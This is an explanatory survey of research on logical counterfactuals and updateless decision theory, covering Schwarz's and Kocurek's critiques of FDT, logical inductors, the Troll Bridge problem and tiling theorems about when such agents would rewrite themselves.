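In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) has no need to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Instead of supposing that a certain function returns a different output than it actually does, an agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". That is an ordinary possibility, since there could be such agents.

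Schwarz doubts that FDT can avoid the principle of explosion when it supposes something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, two-boxing would leave the opaque box both empty and full, and the box would also contain a round square.

He also asks what we should hold fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a different problem. If we imagine it recommending something else here, does its recommendation in the other problem change too? If so, FDT may recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Proof-based UDT links two outputs exactly as far as PA can prove a link, while in FDT whoever draws the graph decides how they are linked.

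Schwarz's example *Procreation* shows why the choice of supposition matters. A person is deciding whether to have children, which would make their life miserable. They would rather exist miserably than not exist, and they believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the father would probably have had none and the person would not exist, so FDT tells the person to have children and be miserable. If the person supposes only "I am the kind of agent who has no children", the father's choice stays as it was, so the person can remain childless and be better off.

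But this narrower supposition also loses some of the cases that motivated FDT. An agent that has been copied can still reason that both would cooperate, because if it had been a different kind of agent, its copy would have been different too. But if two programmers independently write equivalent programs, supposing that one program is the kind of agent who cooperates changes nothing about the other, so defecting looks better. A proof that the two programs are equivalent would link their actions regardless of who wrote them. Schwarz wouldn't count this as a loss, because he thinks defecting is rational even against a perfect copy. For someone who accepts the argument for cooperating with a copy, it is hard to see why the programs' history should matter.

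### Which function is "my algorithm"?

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops Schwarz's suggestion by distinguishing two readings of "my algorithm". They differ in the way that "the number of people in this room" differs from "seven". If there are seven people in the room, the number of people could still have been even, because someone could have left, but seven could not have been even. This is because the description can refer to different numbers in different possible worlds, while the numeral always refers to the same one.

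The phrase "my algorithm" can be read in two ways. Let δ be the mathematical function that represents the algorithm an agent actually uses. If "my algorithm" always refers to δ, its output could not have been different. If it refers to whichever function the agent uses in the world under consideration, its output could have been different, because the agent could have used another function.

According to Kocurek, the second reading is enough to get the verdicts FDT's defenders want, which are taking one box in Newcomb's problem, staying in Damascus, and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He adds that most people don't know which function represents their own decision-making, so it would be odd for them to calculate what would follow if one particular function had returned something else.

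The two readings agree if the agent satisfies a principle that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. This requires the agent to give probability 1 to "my algorithm is δ", with "my algorithm" on the second reading, under each of these suppositions:

- my algorithm, whichever function that is, chooses a
- δ chooses a

Such an agent is certain that it would still have used δ, whatever it had chosen. Given modest further assumptions about how suppositions work, both readings lead to the same expected utilities, and the agent can't avoid counterpossibles. Kocurek thinks that few people satisfy the principle. Someone might come close after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended. He finds the principle more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

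An agent can learn its own code by quining, but knowing its code doesn't by itself imply Counterfactual Robustness, which concerns the code the agent *would have had* if it had chosen differently. The agent can be certain that its algorithm is δ and still believe that it would have been a different program if it had chosen otherwise. Kocurek's argument therefore leaves open whether an agent that knows its own code needs counterpossibles.

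### Can an impossible supposition have coherent probabilities?

Schwarz's other worry applies to agents that do need counterpossibles. FDT calculates expected utilities from probabilities, and an impossible supposition may violate the axioms of probability. Suppose we give probability 1 to "X and not-X". A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so X and not-X must each have probability 1. But the axioms of probability require the two to add up to 1. In the same way, an agent that supposes a false output for δ presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that δ returns a different output.

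Kocurek replies that this argument mixes two meanings of "not". An intuitionistic logician rejects the general principle "X or not-X", and so may give some instances of it a probability below 1. A theorist describing this logician can also introduce a classical "not", for which "X or not-X" always has probability 1. The axioms apply to the theorist's "not", while the supposition uses the agent's. After supposing a contradiction, the agent can give "X and not-X" probability 1 using its own "not" and probability 0 using the classical one, without violating any axiom.

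On this view, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words used to state it and asking what would be true under the new interpretation. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this approach gives the same logic as the impossible-worlds approach.

This answers the worry about coherence, but coherent probabilities can still be useless for making decisions. An agent could suppose that it takes both boxes, interpret its words so that the opaque box is full, and coherently expect $1,001,000. Kocurek acknowledges that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, that this depends on context, and that in a sense the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which similarity rankings or graphs earn them the most. That seems promising for problems they often face, though it wouldn't explain why one ranking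 is correct.

### Forgetting what one will do

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong tries to avoid contradictions altogether. He defines a *raw counterfactual* as a consistent model of the world made by changing parts of a causal model, including its past if necessary. A causal decision theorist's counterfactuals are inconsistent because they describe someone who is disposed to defect until the moment of choice and then cooperates. FDT removes some of the inconsistency by changing every linked decision at once, but it still supposes that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a. Leong would instead replace f, wherever it matters, with a similar function f′ for which f′(x) = b.

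If only one action is consistent with what we know, Leong recommends erasing some of that knowledge. For example, in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the $1,000,000 can infer that it will take one box. If we erase both the sight of the money and the agent's knowledge of its own decision, two consistent possibilities remain:

- an agent that sees the money, takes one box and gets $1,000,000
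- an agent that sees no money, takes both boxes and gets $1,000

Taking one box does better, so Leong endorses it. But the predictor must know what a two-boxer would do on seeing the money, and a two-boxer never sees it. Leong solves this by having the predictor give the agent's program an input that *represents* a full box, even if the agent could never face one.

The same method deals with the five-and-ten problem. The agent forgets that it maximises utility and considers every strategy that takes $5 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so the agent takes $10. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten its choice, which seems a good description.

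It is hard to decide what to forget. Suppose that after the transparent boxes, one-boxers may choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides, different one-boxers end up with different amounts, as do different two-boxers, so neither choice has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

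He also leaves open how similar f′ must be to f. To replace f wherever it matters, we still have to know which parts of the world depend on it. The method gives us a consistent scenario instead of a contradiction, but it needs much the same information about copies and predictors as FDT's graph does.

### If I had acted otherwise, I would have had different code

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later, it simulates A and confirms that A outputs X. It still feels that it could have taken Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is contradictory. The post proposes two ways to avoid imagining such a world.

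*Counterfactual nonrealism* denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can choose by working out what each action implies. Once it knows that it took X, every implication from taking Y is trivially true and no longer useful. The post identifies this with proof-based UDT's approach.

This view fits the result of Williamson's test, and it explains why the observer with the extra axiom misjudged the Newcomb agent. The observer knew too much for its implications about two-boxing to be useful. But the post presents this relativism as a serious drawback, because two agents with different knowledge may be unable to agree on whether a third agent chose well.

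The alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different. No program can have two policies, so its code would also have been different, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked. The robot's belief about its code violates Counterfactual Robustness, because the robot is certain that its code is A but denies that it would have had the same code if it had acted differently.

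The post claims that the chicken rule then becomes unnecessary. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that program A takes $5 does not imply that taking $10 would be bad, because an agent that took $10 wouldn't be program A. The drawback is that we can no longer assume an observation depends only on earlier actions, since what the robot sees about its own code now depends on its whole policy, including actions it hasn't yet taken.

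Demski replied that the most plausible world in which the agent has different code may be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and going left always yields 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself with the same history that goes right anyway. Perhaps such agents mostly exist in worlds where going right yields 100. The real agent would then go right, for a reason unrelated to what going right yields in its own world.

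Demski also sketched how this could prevent the agent from learning. In the example, some possible agents are programmed to go right whenever they have done so less than a certain fraction of the time. If a tenth of these agents live in exceptionally good worlds, the real agent might go right whenever its own share of right turns fell below about 10%, so as not to rule out that it lives in such a world. Demski admitted that this outcome was far from certain.

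The post's author replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If a supposed utility maximiser went right when left was obviously better, we would sooner conclude that it wasn't a maximiser than that maximising utility led it to go right. This is a fair point about which world is more believable, but it doesn't show that the more believable world is a good guide to choosing. The author also conceded that the problem resembles the smoking lesion, where an agent's act is evidence about what sort of agent it is.

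A commenter suggested changing as little as possible, by replacing the robot's code A with A′, which differs only in returning Y in this one situation. Everything else could then stay as it is, and going right would yield what it actually yields. The author accepted this as one version of the proposal. But according to another comment, if something caused the robot to have code A, something in that process must also have been different. If we leave the process unchanged, the contradiction returns, now between the code and its history. If we change it, we have to decide how much of the past to change, and Demski's objection applies again.

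## Can probabilities over logical facts replace proof search?

An agent that relies on proofs can't evaluate an action when it can't find a proof about the result. Against the opponent who copies it 80% of the time, every test fails and the agent takes its default action. Proofs can also be too long to find in a fixed universe if the relevant computation is long enough. Suppose that action 1 pays 10, or nothing if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, and that action 2 pays 5. With any feasible limit on its search, the agent proves only that action 2 pays 5, so it takes action 2. Most people would give the 7 a probability of about 10%, value action 1 at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and take action 1 instead.

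The natural substitute for a proof is a probability. Let P assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about programs. The agent then takes the action a with the largest expected utility conditional on its own output:

E(U() | A() = a) = Σ u × P(U() = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a),

where the sum covers every possible utility u. This is one way to fill in Dai's "mathematical intuition". The agent treats its own output as one more mathematical fact that it hasn't worked out yet. In the copy dilemma, "I cooperate" makes "my copy cooperates" almost certain, so the agent cooperates without needing a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

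### Dividing by zero

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If X implies Y, its laws require P(X) ≤ P(Y). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*. If such a reasoner can work out what its own program returns, it gives every other action probability 0, and the formula above divides by zero.

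A version of the chicken rule avoids this. Before comparing actions, the agent takes any action to which P gives probability 0. If P gives every true sentence positive probability, then no action can have probability 0, because the agent would take it and make a sentence with probability 0 true.

The formula is now defined, but it may still be unreliable. An action with a probability of one in a trillion can have almost any conditional expectation, since the agent has no experience of taking it. The agent could get some experience by taking every action whose probability falls below a small threshold ε, or by taking each action at random with probability ε, which is called *epsilon exploration*. An agent that explores this way will occasionally take a disastrous action to learn its outcome.

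### A market in mathematical sentences

An agent also needs probabilities that a computer can calculate and that are sensible before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues get them from an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day n is the sentence's probability that day. A slow theorem prover publishes results as the market runs. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of up to n characters.

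Traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible winnings don't, judged at each stage by the truth assignments consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. Once the theorem prover has published the sentence, a trader can buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each at no risk. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists.

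Traders must respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in their orders. This lets the market clear even when a sentence refers to its own price. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so everyone should sell. If traders switched abruptly, no price would clear the market, but a trader whose orders change smoothly from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

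Several guarantees follow from the fact that nobody can exploit the prices:

- If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.
- If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.
- If a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible results of its nth run soon add up to about $1, even if each run takes far too long to carry out.
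- In the limit, a sentence that PA can't refute keeps a positive price, even if it is false.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, so we could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical ideal.

To evaluate actions, we need conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define them in the usual way, except that anything conditional on a sentence with probability 0 gets probability 1, and they suggest the principle of explosion as a justification. They prove that conditioning on Y produces a logical inductor for PA with Y as an extra axiom. This result is useful when PA can't refute Y, but otherwise the extended theory is inconsistent and the result guarantees nothing.

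Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees for counterpossibles, but they expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from a false conjecture while the question is still open.

### Bets that never pay out

The gap matters even in the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that faces this problem every day and takes whichever amount has the higher conditional expectation. With some logical inductors, the agent takes $5 every time.

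The problem comes from a single trader who starts with most of the money. Each day, this trader makes conditional bets, which lapse if their condition is false. It bets that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields less, so the agent takes $5. The trader's bets about $5 are accurate and its bets about $10 lapse, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A trader who knows better can't profit by betting the other way, because those bets lapse too. The market corrects false beliefs by making traders lose money on them, so it can't correct false beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

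One reader of the post replied that this example is easy to repair. If the prices obey propositional logic and every published theorem has probability 1, the agent sees at once that taking $10 yields 10. This works, but only because the payoff is easy to prove, and probabilities were meant to handle payoffs that aren't. Another reader suggested funding traders so that the market always gave each action a probability of at least ε. That doesn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, not if the market merely gives that action a positive probability.

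Epsilon exploration forces the agent to take the $10 sometimes. The rich trader then loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. But the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and a predictor may treat these two cases differently.

Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus $100 times the probability that its own inductor assigned to it taking $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. An agent that reliably took $5 would receive about $105. On the rare days when it explored and took $10, it would receive about $110, because nobody can foresee the exploration and the prediction would be the same as usual. It therefore learns that taking $10 is better. As it switches, the predicted probability of taking $5 falls towards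 zero, and the agent ends up with little more than $10. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. In this respect the learning agent does worse than modal UDT, which takes one box when the predictor runs its program.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) builds the testing into the definition of rationality. Its agents also face a series of decisions without knowing all the relevant mathematics. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they promise. In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking $10 and promises 10 would pass its tests, so a rich sceptic couldn't suppress it forever. The approach needs a long series of decisions, though, so an agent that faces a problem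 only once can't test hypotheses this way.

### Troll Bridge

An agent can keep spurious beliefs even after plenty of experience. The clearest example is *Troll Bridge*, which Demski wrote up and credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 0 if it stays put and 10 if it crosses a bridge. But if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the version for proof-based agents, a "bad reason" means that PA is inconsistent. Let the agent use the top-down search, trying "cross" before "stay":

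| World | First test that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crossing → 10 | cross | −10 |
| 1 | staying → 10 | stay | 0 |
| 2 and above | staying → 0 | stay | 0 |

The agent stays. It crosses only at world 0, where the bridge explodes, so "if I cross, I get −10" is true at every world and PA proves it. This adds a penalty to the earlier problem in which the good outcome was A ∧ ¬□⊥. Adding the true axiom ¬□⊥ to PA would again let the agent cross safely, but a troll that checked the consistency of the stronger theory would defeat that agent too.

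This agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent, so it is reasonable enough for it to stay. But its certainty about the explosion seems wrong. One might hope that an agent with probabilities would treat crossing as a gamble. If q is the probability that the bridge explodes, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, so the agent should cross whenever q is less than ½.

Demski shows that it won't. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. It crosses if P(cross) = 0 and stays if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's logic can reason as follows:

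1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent then crosses either because P(cross) = 0 or because crossing has the higher expected utility.
3. Since X is provable, the agent is certain of X, so crossing has an expected utility of −10 whenever P(cross) is positive. Staying provably pays 0. So crossing can't have the higher expected utility.
4. The agent must therefore be crossing because P(cross) = 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
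5. This shows that if X is provable, X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. Even if the penalty were only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still give up the 10, because it is certain of the penalty rather than weighing a risk. Breaking ties in favour of crossing doesn't help, since the troll can count that as a bad reason too, and the same argument works.

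Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An agent with a proof of X would then cross only by exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the bridge would explode either way, so Löb's theorem applies again. Demski claims that a logical inductor agent with exploration might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each crossing, and then find the proof and stop. He omits the derivation for this case. One sceptic doubted that the argument applies to logical inductors and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the money is determined to cross. The answer seems to depend on whether a proved sentence immediately gets probability 1. If it does, the trader can't override the proof.

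A learner that doesn't reason logically can also fail to cross, since the bridge explodes each time the learner explores. But if it starts out optimistic about crossing, it crosses for a good reason, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Its failure depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the agent that accepts proofs doesn't cross, however likely it initially thought a safe crossing was.

X is correct as evidence about the agent. This agent crosses only if something has gone wrong with its reasoning, so someone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. The problem is that the agent uses X to decide whether to cross. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it because only poor players put their queen in danger and poor players would bungle the next moves. Similarly, an evidential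 agent refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

This suggests separating what would happen if the agent crossed from what it should expect on learning that it crosses. But Demski has also argued that if the two differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. We would also again need a theory of where the counterfactual values come from. Abandoning the chicken rule is also unattractive, because it would bring back the spurious proofs that the rule prevents.

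### Would the agent want to rewrite itself?

One test of a decision theory is whether an agent that follows it would want to switch to another. A causal agent facing a future Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself if it could. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) apply this test to versions of UDT that maximise expected utility, and say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They study both of Dai's versions. A UDT 1.0 agent compares expected utilities conditional on "my policy answers observation o with action a", and a UDT 1.1 agent compares them conditional on "my policy is π". "My policy" is the agent's name for whatever it will do, so the condition isn't a contradiction as long as the agent hasn't worked out what that is.

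Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to give certain responses to other observations. Demski and colleagues assume that each has a harmless look-alike, such as a robot only pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. Given a policy that includes self-modification, we can construct one that behaves the same from the outside by replacing each such action with its look-alike and writing the forced responses directly into the policy.

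For UDT 1.1, the only further assumption is that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, so **UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.** Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent can't predict everything it will later think of.

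UDT 1.0 chooses its responses one at a time, so it does face the question of trust. It may also have a good reason to rewrite itself, because choosing responses separately can produce a worse combination, as in the earlier problem with two copies and two buttons. The simplest theorem about UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

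Their main theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. Suppose an agent that sees o could rewrite itself so as to give response b to another observation, o′. The proof compares the rewrite with the ordinary actions available at o:

1. The rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike would be if the agent were already going to answer o′ with b. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
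2. That is no better than the best combination of an ordinary action at o and a response to o′.
3. The agent need not know which response belongs to the best combination. It expects to do at least as well by taking the best ordinary action and relying on itself to give that response, whatever it is.
4. The agent is certain that this response is the one UDT 1.0 would pick at o′, and certain that it follows UDT 1.0. So relying on itself to give that response adds nothing to what it already believes.
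5. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

This agent trusts its later decision because of how it will make that decision, without predicting the result. But this requires strong assumptions, including that each rewrite can change only one response, can't trigger further rewrites, and always works. Step 3 requires the agent, before it makes a choice, to estimate the choice's value as accurately as it would afterward, or else to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Step 4 again rules out problems like the one with the two buttons.

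The fairness assumptions are meant to exclude worlds that punish agents for how they think, as the troll does. The theorems also concern whether an agent is stable, not whether it chooses well. Under the same assumptions, an agent certain that crossing yields −10 will also assign −10 to rewriting itself to cross, so it won't prefer to change the reasoning that keeps it off the bridge. The theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself.

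### Looking for a prior worth consulting

The theorems take the agent's conditional expectations as given. A logical inductor could supply them, but an updateless agent is supposed to act on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs can be almost anything.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why updating isn't a safe alternative. An agent can take 5 or 10. It knows the value of a bit b, a mathematical fact that a powerful predictor doesn't yet know. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor thinks it would have taken 5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. But an agent that has learned that b is 0 gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes 10. An agent that has learned that b is 1 can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. This is counterfactual mugging with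 a mathematical fact in place of the coin. Poker players face a similar problem when they play a weak hand to conceal what they would do with a strong one.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that ignores what it has learned only when there is a reason to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 on heads to receive $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay if 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right when the uncertainty is about coins,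 but nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

One difficulty is specifying what such an agent observes. It changes its mind by thinking as well as by looking, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its entire state of belief as the observation. But each day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be much longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, and these rules would let us treat the inductor's changes of mind as ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with a few others, would allow a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto didn't produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues don't consider the version of UDT it produced very good.

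In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to find a more general limit on self-modification. It argues from Kleene's recursion theorem that self-reference leaves a gap in any attempt to verify that a rewrite raises expected utility. Better utility estimates can't close the gap by themselves. One also has to restrict the computation, for example by considering only finitely many proposals. The restrictions on rewriting in Demski's main theorem may therefore be hard to remove entirely, though the two results make different assumptions.

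Demski has since given lower priority to trying to combine UDT with learning. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, he now studies agents that do update, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.
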